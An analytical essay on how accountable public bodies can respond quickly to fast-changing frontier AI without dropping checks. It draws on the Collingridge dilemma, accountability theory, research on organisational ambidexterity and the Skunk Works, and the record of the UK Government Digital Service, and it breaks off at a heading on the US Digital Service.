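# How accountable public bodies can keep pace with fast AI change without abandoning caution

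## What must a public body do quickly, and what must it not skip?

The pacing problem occurs when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule, and courts may need years more to settle whether the rule is lawful. Some risks therefore stay under rules written for an older technology, and others under none. Lawyers developed the idea while studying fields such as genetics and nanotechnology, and have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI).

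The gap between the speed of AI and the speed of public bodies mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which developers now replace within weeks or months. The governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a recurring scientific review of general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second edition and had more than 100 contributors. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the gap between the technology's pace and the available safeguards "a critical challenge" (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, said the relative speed of AI and of governments keeps her up at night (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting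 for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

Governments can narrow the gap by slowing the technology or by speeding up their own institutions. Anthropic, a US developer of frontier models, has itself called for "pacing the frontier", according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But a single agency can seldom set the pace of a technology, while it has some control over its own. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommends codes and standards that are not legally binding, and concedes that they are "far from a perfect tool".

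Some of the lag between innovation and regulation is deliberate. If regulators write rules at the first sign of an innovation, it may come to nothing, and they may frame the rules badly because they know too little. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* lists this wait for information among the positive causes of the lag.

### Speed and foresight

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is the classic statement of the information problem. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, firms, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but no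 one could have predicted the air pollution.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, but this seems to oversimplify. An agency that could make a rule overnight would have closed the pacing gap in 1908 and still would not have known which rule to make. Speed helps later, when an agency that notices harm sooner can act before the technology is entrenched.

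Collingridge reached a similar conclusion. He thought prediction was hopeless and advised making decisions that are easy to correct. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling explain that this means keeping several options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and looking for cases where people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that no one had foreseen. The mistakes that do turn up may also be trivial. Croy concludes, more mildly than Collingridge, that developers should always keep some correctable options among those they pursue. The objection also applies to public bodies, since a standing team of testers costs the same in a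 year when it finds nothing.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Nuclear power and civil aviation became safe because engineers built redundancy into equipment and routines. The article finds the dilemma harder to manage when a harm's cause is newly discovered, when the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, or when the technology is loosely bounded, as it considers AI to be. It also counts late regulation as a success only where the damage stays reversible in the meantime. The record on cars therefore gives little reassurance about AI.

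### Regulators, institutes and those who question them

Within the limits of its statute, a regulator can demand information, impose conditions, fine a firm or forbid a sale. An AI safety institute tests advanced models and advises on their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The Star reports that the UK institute has no regulatory power and that developers do not tell it how they train their models. An institute can publish a finding within days because the finding obliges nobody to do anything, but the finding protects the public only once a body with legal power acts on it.

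Both kinds of body spend public money and exercise public authority, so both need to be accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, perhaps a parliament, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is enough, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister.

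The definition excludes transparency and consultation, which are often mistaken for accountability. An agency that publishes its test results is transparent, but it is held to account only if a particular forum examines them. Consulting widely lets an agency hear views before it decides, but doesn't involve anyone judging the agency.

Bovens values accountability because it lets voters and their representatives control those who act in their name, guards against corruption and abuse of power, and makes officials learn from their failures. Accountability comes mostly after the fact, as do the steps of explanation, debate and consequences in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. An agency that must answer for a decision next month therefore need not take longer over it today, provided it keeps a record of what it knew and why it acted. Bovens also accepts that a body can have too many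 forums, in a "dysfunctional accumulation", so an agency that merges two duplicate reports has not necessarily escaped anyone's control.

Oversight is the scrutiny of a body by others, such as ministers, legislatures, auditors, independent commissions and courts. Most of Bovens's forums are overseers of this kind. They protect independence of judgement, since they may catch errors that the body itself cannot see or would rather not see. Some oversight happens before a decision takes effect, as when a minister must sign an order, and only this kind can delay the decision.

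Due process is the set of procedural protections that a public body owes to those its decision affects: legal authority for the decision, notice, reasons, a chance to answer and independent review. If a regulator orders a developer to withdraw a model, due process lets the developer see the case against it and perhaps show that the testers misread their results. Accountability, by contrast, lets a legislature ask why the regulator made the order, or why it took a year to do so. A regulator could give the developer full due process and still answer to no one for acting too late. The amount of process the law requires varies with the case, and an institute that only gives advice will usually owe less than a regulator that gives orders.

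### Caution and delay

Caution is better understood as a rule about order than as slowness. It requires certain evidence before a certain step, and its effect depends on which step has to wait. A drug regulator holds back the sale, so patients wait while the evidence is gathered. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a regulatory culture in which a technology may go ahead unless someone establishes a compelling reason to the contrary. There, the restriction has to wait, and the public is exposed while the evidence is gathered. An official who asks for one more study is therefore being careful in the drug case but may be reckless in the other.

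An example with invented numbers shows when an agency should wait. Suppose a wrong decision about a model would cost £100 million, and another month of testing would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 20% to 15%. The extra month is then worth 5% of £100 million, or £5 million. The agency should test if the uncontrolled model does an expected £2 million of harm each month, but act now if it does £8 million. If the agency could easily reverse its decision, so that a mistake cost only £20 million, the extra month would be worth only £1 million. The agency should then act now even at the lower rate of harm, and correct any mistake later.

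Real agencies rarely have such numbers. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* proposes that, where waiting is unacceptable, regulators should adopt controls before they know the ideal terms, keep the ability to tighten or loosen them, and delegate more of the choice to technically competent bodies. It acknowledges that firms would have less clear recourse and that power would shift away from elected decision-makers. An agency that acts on thinner evidence therefore needs stronger review afterwards.

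### Where the time goes

Response time is the time a body takes to notice a development, understand it, decide, act and correct its mistakes. Noticing may depend on a developer's warning or news reports. Understanding requires access to the model and people who can test it. Deciding requires legal authority, and often consultation and a signature. Acting lasts until the firm complies. Correcting mistakes includes hearing appeals, considering new evidence and withdrawing bad rules. Reformers tend to focus on the middle steps. Yet a regulator that issues orders in a week but needs three years to withdraw a mistaken one is still slow by Collingridge's standard, which is how soon people discover and remedy a mistake.

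A body can shorten these stages in four ways:

- It can remove waiting, such as the weeks when a file sits between two signatures.
- It can run steps in parallel.
- It can prepare in advance, by hiring, contracting, consulting and drafting before the need arises.
- It can omit a check, and decide without the test, the consultation or the second opinion.

Omitting a step always gives up protection, while the other methods can lose some if used carelessly. Time that looks idle may be when respondents write their objections, so before cutting it a manager should ask whether anyone learns or contributes anything during it. People who comment on a proposal while the tests are still running may never see the results. An agency that settles its criteria years ahead may find that they don't fit the model it has to assess.

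Suppose an agency learns of a new frontier model but employs nobody who can test it. If it then spends five months hiring, three negotiating access with the developer, two testing, three consulting and two deliberating, it will not be able to act for 15 months.

| Step | In sequence | Overlapped | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | months 0–5 | months 0–5 | already done |
| Gaining access | months 5–8 | months 0–3 | already done |
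| Testing | months 8–10 | months 5–7 | months 0–1 |
| Consulting | months 10–13 | months 5–8 | months 1–2 |
| Deciding | months 13–15 | months 8–10 | months 2–3 |
| Total | 15 months | 10 months | 3 months |

Overlapping the steps saves five months without skipping any. Negotiators can talk to the developer during recruitment, and consultation can open on the day testing starts. The agency publishes its results at month seven, which gives respondents one month to consider them, compared with three in the slow sequence. This loss is small, and the agency could make up for it by adding a few weeks.

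Preparing in advance saves far more time. In this case the agency already has testers and an access agreement. It has also consulted on its thresholds, meaning which test results would justify which restrictions, so it asks for comments only on this model. Ready-made tests and settled thresholds cut testing and deciding to a month each. The agency did most of the missing work earlier and paid for it without knowing whether a dangerous model would ever appear, which is the cost Croy had in mind. Testing may take even less than a month. The UK institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, though that doesn't show when the testing began.

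Anthropic launched larger models eight times between 5 February and 9 November 2026, with a median gap of 42 days. Its *Release notes* (2026) lists the first seven launches, through 22 September: Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The gaps between them were 70, 42, 12, 45, 39 and 21 days. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces the eighth, 48 days later. An agency that began the 15-month sequence on 5 February would finish in May 2027. The overlapped version would end on 5 December 2026, after seven further launches. If an agency had begun the prepared version on the day of any of the first six launches, one or two newer models would have been out by the time it finished.

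An agency might reasonably skip a model that doesn't move the frontier, such as Opus 5, which Anthropic presented as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price. But the three Fable launches came 84 and 69 days apart, so a three-month process, at about 91 days, would be too slow even for those. Overlapping some of the last three steps might shorten the prepared version to two months, which would fit between Fable launches but would still be longer than the median gap between all launches.

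An agency that consults fully and decides separately on each release will usually be ruling on a model the developer has already replaced. It can avoid this and keep its checks in two ways. It can decide in advance for a class of models, defined by what they can do, and then test each new model against that decision. Or it can issue a provisional order based on test results and consult while the order is in force. The second approach depends heavily on later correction, because unless the order expires on a fixed date, a measure that went without consultation for a few weeks may never get it.

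## Do separate fast teams and ambidextrous organisations perform better?

Preparing for change takes staff and money away from an agency's current cases. Management scholars call searching for new ways of working "exploration", and refining and running existing ones "exploitation". An ambidextrous organisation manages both. Scholars disagree about whether a separate team should do the exploring, and most of their evidence comes from companies.

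### Why daily work crowds out search

Hill (2023), in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, credits the organisation theorist Robert Duncan with first applying the word "ambidextrous" to organisations in 1976. Duncan was concerned with innovation projects. People starting a project must search widely and gather information, and strict procedures get in their way. People putting it into practice need rules and a clear chain of command. Duncan therefore advised organisations to switch between a loose structure and a tight one.

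March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, explained why organisations tend to neglect exploration. Its returns are less certain than those of exploitation, arrive later, and are felt further from the people who do the work. A caseworker who shortens a form, for example, sees the benefit this week. Practice then makes the familiar activity more productive, which encourages the organisation to do more of it. An organisation can become so good at an inferior method that a better one its staff have barely tried looks worse. A regulator might become expert at reading developers' paperwork and never learn to test a model.

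March also simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts about the world. Nobody observes the facts directly. Members gradually adopt the organisation's official view of each fact, and the organisation revises that view by copying members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. The official view ended up most accurate when the organisation learned quickly from its members and they adopted its view slowly. When they adopted it quickly, everyone soon agreed, and the organisation had no dissenters left to learn from. A public body in a hurry might take this as a warning that quick agreement can preserve a mistake. But the result follows from March's assumptions, and he didn't test it on a real organisation.

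Scholars have proposed three remedies. One is structural ambidexterity, which O'Reilly and Tushman began to develop in 1996 and advocate in *The Ambidextrous Organization*. The exploring unit has its own staff, processes and culture, so that daily work does not absorb it. The heads of the old and new units belong to one senior team, so that the units share money, expertise and customers.

In contextual ambidexterity, the same staff do both kinds of work and decide how to divide their time. Gibson and Birkinshaw (2004) argue in *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* that managers can make this work by combining ambitious goals and clear standards with support and trust. The danger is that staff put urgent work first every day, which is the problem March described.

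Sequential ambidexterity means the whole organisation alternates between periods of exploration and exploitation, much as Duncan advised. It spares managers from running two cultures at once. But a regulator can't suspend its caseload while it explores, and developers won't hold back a new model until the regulator is ready to explore again.

### What the Skunk Works cut and what it kept

A skunkworks unit is a small, protected team that may work outside an organisation's normal procedures. The name comes from the American aircraft maker Lockheed. In June 1943 the US Army told Lockheed that it urgently needed a jet fighter to counter Germany's. Lockheed let an engineer, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, take people from other projects. According to Rich (1995), in *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*, Johnson assembled 23 engineers and 103 mechanics, who built the prototype, the XP-80, in 143 days.

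Part of the speed came from starting before the contract was signed. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* dates the formal contract to 16 October 1943, four months after work began. If the team had waited for it and then worked at the same pace, the job would have taken almost nine months instead of under five. Lockheed bore the risk that the army might never sign. The team also saved time by designing the aircraft around an existing British jet engine.

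Johnson later turned his way of working into 14 rules, which Libarynth's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")* reproduces from Lockheed's website. His first priority was small teams, with 10% to 25% of the usual number of people. He allowed few reports, let engineers change drawings easily, and gave suppliers more of the basic inspection to avoid duplication. He kept outsiders away from the project and insisted that the company flight-test its own aircraft.

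Johnson also kept many checks. The team had to record important work thoroughly. Every month it reviewed its costs, including money already committed and the projected cost of finishing. It agreed the specifications with the military before the contract, and Johnson recommended listing any important military requirements the team would knowingly not meet, and why. The customer had its own project office, which he wanted "strong but small" and in daily contact with the team. Johnson had almost complete control, but he answered to a division president or someone higher.

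The rules mostly reduced the number of people who could hold up the work. Those who remained could still question it and had the authority to settle matters quickly. In Bovens's terms for accountability, Johnson had to explain himself to few forums, but each had power over him. Rich recalls that Johnson also returned development contracts to the Department of Defense several times because early work showed that the aircraft would not be effective.

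These accounts come from people with reason to admire the unit. Rich worked for Johnson and was writing a memorial, and Lockheed Martin sells the unit's products and has trademarked its name. Their figures also differ. Lockheed Martin puts the XP-80 seven days ahead of schedule and Rich puts it 37 days ahead, although Rich also mentions an agreement to deliver within 90 days, which would make the aircraft 53 days late. Outsiders could not easily check these figures, since most of Johnson's reports were still secret when Rich wrote. Although the unit built the prototype quickly to counter the German threat, the war ended before the fighter could see combat.

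The rules are weak evidence about what caused the success. Johnson formalised them only in the early 1950s, years after the XP-80 flew, and *Kelly Johnson's Rules*, another copy of the list, records that their wording has changed since. Other companies may have run small, secretive teams by similar rules without notable results.

### How far to isolate the team

Fosfuri and Rønde (2009), in *Leveraging resistance to change and the skunk works model of innovation*, give a theoretical reason for isolating such a team. In their mathematical model, a research department promotes an innovation that would require costly adjustments from production workers. The production department resists by improving the existing technology, so that the innovation looks less worthwhile. This rivalry makes both departments work harder, and firms do better when the two are evenly matched. But the researchers may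 also drop radical ideas for ones that will meet less resistance. The firm can prevent this by isolating them, though it presumably gives up some of the useful rivalry.

The workers in this model resist change because it burdens them. In a public body, a lawyer who objects to a faster procedure may instead be protecting a company's chance to respond. An agency that shuts the lawyer out of the team's work reduces resistance to change but also removes that protection.

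Isolation can also leave a team short of money, as O'Reilly and Tushman show with the newspaper *USA Today*. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, gave an online news service free rein. The service's head hired outsiders and put them on a different floor. By the end of the decade the service made a small profit but grew slowly, because the newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and kept most of the money. Curley then kept the units separate but made their heads meet daily, tied executives' bonuses to results across print, web and television, and dismissed 40% of his executive team. The newspaper made $60 million during the internet collapse, when other papers' profits plunged.

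### The evidence from firms

O'Reilly and Tushman also compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted an attempt as a success if the product did well commercially or if the firm applied what it had learned.

| Design | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ambidextrous: separate unit, shared senior management | 15 | more than 90% |
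| Functional: inside the existing departments | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team: inside the firm, outside its management hierarchy | 9 | none |
| Unsupported team: outside both the firm's structure and its hierarchy | 4 | none |

The unsupported teams most resemble the popular idea of a skunkworks, and all four failed. But four is a small sample, and even if such teams succeeded 40% of the time, all four would fail about one time in eight. Johnson's unit doesn't fit this category, since he had the company president's approval and answered to senior management.

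The fairest test of separation compares ambidextrous with functional designs, because both were part of the management hierarchy. The gap is large, but managers chose the designs and may have reserved separate units and senior attention for the projects they believed in most. The figures are also rough, since a quarter of seven attempts is not a whole number.

Projects that changed design offer somewhat better evidence, because each can be compared before and after the change. Seven of the eight projects that moved to an ambidextrous design improved substantially, and two of the three that moved away from one got substantially worse. But firms tend to reorganise projects that are doing badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Firms also change other things at the same time, as Curley did with his bonuses and dismissals.

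O'Reilly and Tushman mention an exception for innovations meant to replace an existing product directly, where functional designs did as well as ambidextrous ones. A faster way of making the same rules is such a replacement, so the study gives little reason to set up a separate unit for it. The study gives more reason to set up a separate unit for work that an agency has never done, such as testing models.

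He and Wong (2004), in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, tested a broader claim on 206 manufacturing firms. Sales grew faster in firms that pursued both explorative and exploitative innovation strategies, and more slowly where the two were out of balance. But the results don't show whether separate teams did the work. Growth may also have come before the exploration, since a firm with rising sales can afford to explore.

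Gibson and Birkinshaw's survey of 4,195 people in 41 business units supports a different way of organising. Units with the supportive context they describe were more ambidextrous and performed better. Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019), in *Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity*, combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations to find out when each approach works. Separation helped firms of all sizes balance the two activities, especially in high-technology settings, but service firms balanced them better without it. A body that tests AI models and also handles applications or complaints resembles both high-technology and service firms in some ways. The study also measured balance rather than performance. Chehab and Liu find it still unclear from the literature whether firms perform better when they balance the activities across units or within each one.

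### Small effects and disputed measures

*Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (Junni, Sarala and colleagues, 2013), a meta-analysis of studies of firms, found that the link between ambidexterity and performance depends heavily on the setting and the researchers' methods. The link is stronger outside manufacturing. It is also stronger when managers rate their own organisation's performance and when researchers collect all their data at one time.

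Both of those methods can produce a link where none exists. A manager who thinks well of the firm will tend to score its innovation, efficiency and results highly. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether ambidexterity led to success or success paid for ambidexterity. It also misses the firms that tried to do both and went bankrupt. This selection on success affects the Skunk Works story even more, since people rarely write histories of secret teams that failed.

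*Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* (Kerry and DeSimone, 2019) reports that Junni and colleagues' analysis found a corrected overall correlation of only 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in performance between firms. The effect may be larger in some settings, but a public body shouldn't expect much from ambidexterity in itself.

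Researchers do not even agree on how to measure it. They usually score a firm on exploration and on exploitation, then combine the scores in one of three ways:

- Taking the difference between the scores, where a small gap counts as balance. A firm that scores 5 out of 5 on both then looks exactly as ambidextrous as one that scores 1 on both.
- Adding the scores. A firm with 5 and 1 then equals a firm with 3 and 3, although the first has hardly any balance.
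- Multiplying the scores, which gives those two firms 5 and 9. This rewards doing both, but Kerry and DeSimone object that the usual statistical treatment assumes the two activities are nearly unrelated, while the theory has them reinforcing each other.

Kerry and DeSimone suspect that such measures, rather than the theory, explain the weak results. They reanalysed 50 studies covering 11,743 observations and found that the part of performance exploration and exploitation predicted jointly was larger than the part either predicted alone. This fits the idea that the two activities strengthen each other, but the same result would appear if well-run firms did both well, or if optimistic managers gave high scores to everything.

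Zhou, Dekkers and Chia (2023), in *Are James March's 'exploration' and 'exploitation' separable?*, go further and doubt that the two activities are distinct. They reviewed research on innovation management and concluded that the evidence does not really support separating them. March argued for a trade-off between the activities but did little to justify the division. Zhou and colleagues also cite the management writer Peter Drucker, who thought successful innovation accumulates from simple, focused experiments under systematic management, so the same work is both exploratory and routine. For example, an evaluator who runs a standard test on a new model may discover a behaviour nobody had thought to test for, which makes the work hard to classify as either exploration or exploitation.

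The doubt seems justified for individual tasks, but it weakens the research more than the case for a separate team. Even if every task mixes the two activities, a manager can still protect some people's time from the daily caseload. A survey, however, will produce numbers of uncertain meaning if it asks managers to score two inseparable activities separately.

### What public bodies can borrow

Only 40 of the 533 works on ambidexterity in a 2024 review concerned public administration, and all 40 dated from 2015 or later. The public-sector research relies largely on interviews, surveys and literature reviews.

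Palm and Lilja (2017), in *Key enabling factors for organizational ambidexterity in the public sector*, interviewed managers at two public organisations in Sweden and identified nine factors that help organisations become ambidextrous. The most important was leeway for exploration. They also found that some quality management values and tools support ambidexterity, while others work against it. Managers are well placed to describe what gets in their way, but the study did not compare bodies with and without leeway, so it can't show that leeway improves decisions or shortens response times.

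Boukamel and Emery's *Evolution of organizational ambidexterity in the public sector* (2017) divides the modern history of public innovation into three periods. In the first, which lasted until the 1970s, people expected public bodies to be predictable and stable, and innovation was "simply not an option". Boukamel and Emery inferred this history from 116 works, mostly by scholars, so it may reflect changes in what scholars wrote about as much as changes in what agencies did. Their explanation of the tension between stability and innovation is more useful than their dates. Public bodies deliver equal treatment through standardised, closely monitored processes that leave little room to experiment. Weak competition also makes it harder for them to notice that they need to change, and political pressure can raise or lower the priority of exploration for reasons unrelated to its value.

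More encouragingly, Dutch survey work by Gieske and colleagues found that public organisations can innovate while optimising existing services, and that the combination is good for performance. Their research also suggests that a single task in public services often involves competing goals. A prison officer, for example, may look for new ways to rehabilitate a prisoner while keeping the prison secure, and a reorganisation cannot split those duties between different people. This favours the contextual approach for front-line work.

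Findings about company profit and innovation apply only partly to public bodies. Sales growth has no close equivalent in a regulator, which doesn't lose customers when it is slow. To find out whether a fast team helped, a regulator would have to measure how soon it acted, how often it was wrong and how quickly it corrected its mistakes, and none of the company studies measured these. A regulator's bad decisions also affect companies and citizens who cannot choose another regulator, whereas shareholders who dislike a firm's experiments can sell their shares.

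A public agency must treat applicants equally, which limits what a separate team may do differently. Suppose a fast unit clears one developer's model in six weeks while the ordinary office takes ten months to clear a competitor's similar model. The competitor has a fair complaint even if both decisions are correct. A company can launch a product in one city before another without explaining why, but the agency has to justify the difference. It could do so by publishing its criteria for sending cases to the fast unit and applying the same legal test in both offices.

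Legality is a stricter limit. Lockheed could start work without a signed contract because the main risk was to its own money. A regulator may study a model, run tests and draft an order while its lawyers are still working out what powers it has, but it can't issue the order until they have finished. It also can't keep outsiders away as Johnson did, because it answers to legislatures, auditors and courts, not just a single customer. Where secrecy is necessary, some of those overseers would still need access to the secret material.

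The company evidence therefore applies best to work that binds nobody, such as inventing tests, building prototypes and drafting criteria. A protected team can do this under looser procedures and then pass the results to staff who give notice, hear objections and decide. The *USA Today* case shows that the handover can fail if the receiving staff have no reason to cooperate, so one senior official needs to be responsible for both groups. That official will have less power than Curley had, because the head of a public body can seldom replace 40% of its senior staff or pay them bonuses for sharing. Governments have nevertheless set up separate units, most visibly the digital service teams that build or repair public services, and have had to find other ways to get departments to work with them.

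## What have digital service teams achieved, and what happened when one gained power over other agencies?

Digital service teams grew out of expensive failures in government computing. In the 1980s and 1990s many governments handed most of this work to contractors and kept too few experts to judge what they were buying. Britain outsourced especially heavily. *Digital government units* (Clarke, 2019), which compares the first six teams, describes how British departments signed long contracts at inflated prices, and how different departments often paid separately for systems that did the same job. By 2009 the government was spending more than £16 billion a year on IT. In 2011 it set up the Government Digital Service (GDS), the first national team of its kind, under Mike Bracken, who had led The Guardian newspaper's move online.

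### How the teams work

The six teams are GDS, the US Digital Service and 18F in the United States, and units in Australia, Canada and the Canadian province of Ontario. All began at the centre of government, where they could work across departments, and all kept their own offices and culture. This resembles structural ambidexterity, except that no shared senior team ran both the new unit and the departments whose services it wanted to change. The teams therefore depended on a powerful sponsor. GDS had Francis Maude, minister for the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. GDS officials worried that their team might not survive a reshuffle that moved him.

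The teams mix software engineers with designers and product managers, who decide what to build next. Many members come from technology companies. *Digital Service Teams* (Mergel, 2017) reports that the US government used a rarely exercised hiring power to bring in outside experts for short "tours of duty", after which they returned to their previous jobs. This suits an emergency repair better than a system that must run for 20 years, because the person who understands the code may have left by the time it breaks. Mergel recommends putting non-technical government employees on the teams as well.

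They also release work in stages. Under the older "waterfall" method, a department fixes its requirements, builds for years and lets the public use the system only near the end. GDS released early versions of its website, GOV.UK, and changed them in response to users. Suppose an online form confuses a third of the people who fill it in. A team that publishes a rough version in week six will know by week seven, while a team using the waterfall method may not find out until year three, after paying for the finished system. Staged release still includes testing, but does it earlier. But the method relies on mistakes doing little harm before they are fixed, as is usually true of a web page. An error in a system that pays pensions can hurt people before the next version is ready.

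The teams differ most in their power over other departments. GDS could refuse IT spending and IT hiring anywhere in central government, so a department that ignored its standards risked losing the money. The US teams offered help instead. They told agencies their web design standards were optional, and agencies paid 18F by the project. In 2017 GDS had 653 staff and a budget of about $140 million, while the new Canadian unit had 19 staff. Clarke warns against comparing these numbers directly, because the units serve populations of different sizes and GDS had taken on duties that other governments spread among several bodies. Clarke interviewed only five officials, all from GDS, so the account of the other teams relies on public documents.

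### GDS's results, claimed and audited

GDS's best-known product is GOV.UK, which replaced departments' separate websites with one. It won a Design of the Year award in 2013, and the UK ranked first in the United Nations' e-government survey in 2016. *Organising for Digital Delivery* (2021), by an advisory group called the Digital Economy Council, notes that the UK later fell behind Denmark, Australia and South Korea. The Cabinet Office and another department had asked the council in 2020 to review the whole digital function. Prizes and rankings show that the website was good of its kind, but they are weak evidence of whether people got decisions sooner.

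The claimed savings are harder to assess. GDS claimed to have saved £1.7 billion in 2014 alone. The Digital Economy Council estimates £2.3 billion over a later four-year period, or about £575 million a year, mainly from spending controls and joint purchasing. The two figures may count different things, and both depend on a guess about what departments would otherwise have done. If GDS rejects a £10 million project and the department manages with one costing £6 million, GDS can record a saving of £4 million. But the finance ministry might have cut the project anyway, and if the cheaper system arrives a year late, the recorded saving leaves out the harm to the public from the delay.

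The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, was less impressed. Clarke reports its 2017 finding that GDS and departments had "struggled to manage more complicated programs" once they moved beyond putting services online. Of the 25 services GDS had chosen as early examples of what it could do, it estimated that 12 would bring benefits greater than their development costs within ten years and that ten would not. This estimate is more persuasive than GDS's savings claim because it is unfavorable to GDS.

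Verify was GDS's clearest failure. It was supposed to let people prove their identity online once, through private companies, and then use any government service. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) found that 3.6 million people had signed up by February 2019, against a target of 25 million by 2020. Only 48% of those who tried to prove their identity succeeded, when GDS had expected 90%. Nineteen services used it, though GDS had planned for 46 by March 2018. The scheme had cost £154 million by the end of 2018.

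The Digital Economy Council blames failures such as Verify on neglect of ordinary good practice: clear product ownership, development in small steps, resistance to extra features, and maintenance after launch. GDS had been urging others to do much of this. According to Clarke, Verify also failed because some departments could not adopt it easily or quickly and kept their own systems. GDS could veto a department's purchases, but this gave it much less power to make a tax or benefits office rebuild a working service around a product that rejected half its users.

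Responsibility for digital identity has moved several times since. Prime Minister Keir Starmer put the Cabinet Office in charge of a new scheme and left GDS to design and build it, Computer Weekly reported. In July 2026 the government moved both identity policy and GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). One minister now oversees both policy and construction, but anyone asking why the service is late may have to question three departments.

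GDS's power also made it enemies. A communications manager in one department told an interviewer in 2013 that GDS staff were "not troubled by the twin demons of modesty and humility". Other officials resented hearing from newcomers that they had been doing their jobs badly for years. GDS later softened its tone, brought departments' staff into its spending reviews and planned to train 3,000 civil servants a year. These changes don't seem to have been enough. When McKinsey surveyed department heads in late 2018, they had less confidence in GDS than in any other centrally run function.

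Part of this resentment has a constitutional basis. A British minister answers to Parliament for a department's failures. If GDS designed the service and controlled the budget, the minister may have to defend someone else's decision, and Parliament may not know whom to question. In 2017 the National Audit Office warned of "unclear accountabilities" for this reason. The Digital Economy Council recommended that departments take main responsibility for their own technology, while a smaller centre sets standards and checks on them every quarter. GDS built a performance monitoring system in 2012, but by 2020 only 91 of 777 services were still sending it data.

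By then some departments could work quickly on their own. The council praises the tax authority's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of more than nine million workers during the pandemic, and the Home Office's registration of over 3.5 million people for settled status after Brexit. GDS may deserve some credit, since it had spent years promoting the methods these departments used. Clarke suggests the methods may matter more than having a special unit. Estonia and New Zealand became leaders in digital government without one. New Zealand relied on a committee of deputy chief executives from nine agencies, and its chief technology officer argued that this made progress easier to sustain.

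### CustomerFirst and the "NewCo" model

In January 2026 the British government returned to the idea of a protected team with CustomerFirst, a unit within the Government Digital Service (GDS). The unit is led by Tristan Thomas, formerly of the online bank Monzo, and co-chaired by Greg Jackson, chief executive of Octopus Energy, according to *Government customer services to be modernised with help of industry experts*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then GDS's parent. It plans to work with up to four public bodies over a two-year pilot. GDS's *CustomerFirst* (2026) describes the unit's method, "NewCo", as a semi-autonomous model in which teams operate outside the constraints of older systems and procedures.

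In the Government Digital Service (GDS) paper *Testing a different way to improve complex public services* (2026), NewCo is a small mixed team rather than a new company. It has temporary freedom to examine a whole service, find out which rules are really fixed and test changes within agreed limits. The team needs a clear owner for the results and access to everyone involved in the service, from policy officials to call handlers. It doesn't create a permanent parallel organisation at the start. Changes that work may go back into the existing service or lead to a larger reorganisation. GDS cites as precedents its own early years and the rescue of Universal Credit, the UK's main welfare benefit. Because a supporter of the model chose these examples, they show that it can work but not how often it does.

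The first partner is the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), whose Drivers Medical service decides whether people with certain health conditions may drive. According to the Government Digital Service's *Putting customers first* (2026), the service expects about 900,000 notifications this financial year, and its average wait for a decision consistently exceeds the 50-day target. That is about 2,470 notifications a day, so if each needs a decision and the average wait is more than 50 days, more than 123,000 cases are open at any time. Each ten-day cut in the average wait would reduce that number by about 25,000.

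Redesigned forms can only partly shorten the wait, because many decisions need information from a family doctor, whom neither DVLA nor CustomerFirst employs. A team could also cut the wait by asking for less medical evidence, but that might leave more unsafe drivers on the road, so the pilot needs to measure wrong decisions as well as waiting times. GDS plans to test changes on a small scale first and has committed to keeping road users safe.

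Its spring announcements contain plans but no outcomes. GDS has since published early lessons from the DVLA work, and the pilot's success will be assessed after two years, according to Government Transformation's *Case study*. In July 2026, six months after the pilot's launch, the government broke up DSIT, which had housed it, and moved the department's functions elsewhere. A semi-autonomous team may cope better with such a move than an ordinary office, but this one's sponsors have changed before it has had time to show many results.

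### The US Digital Service and 18F

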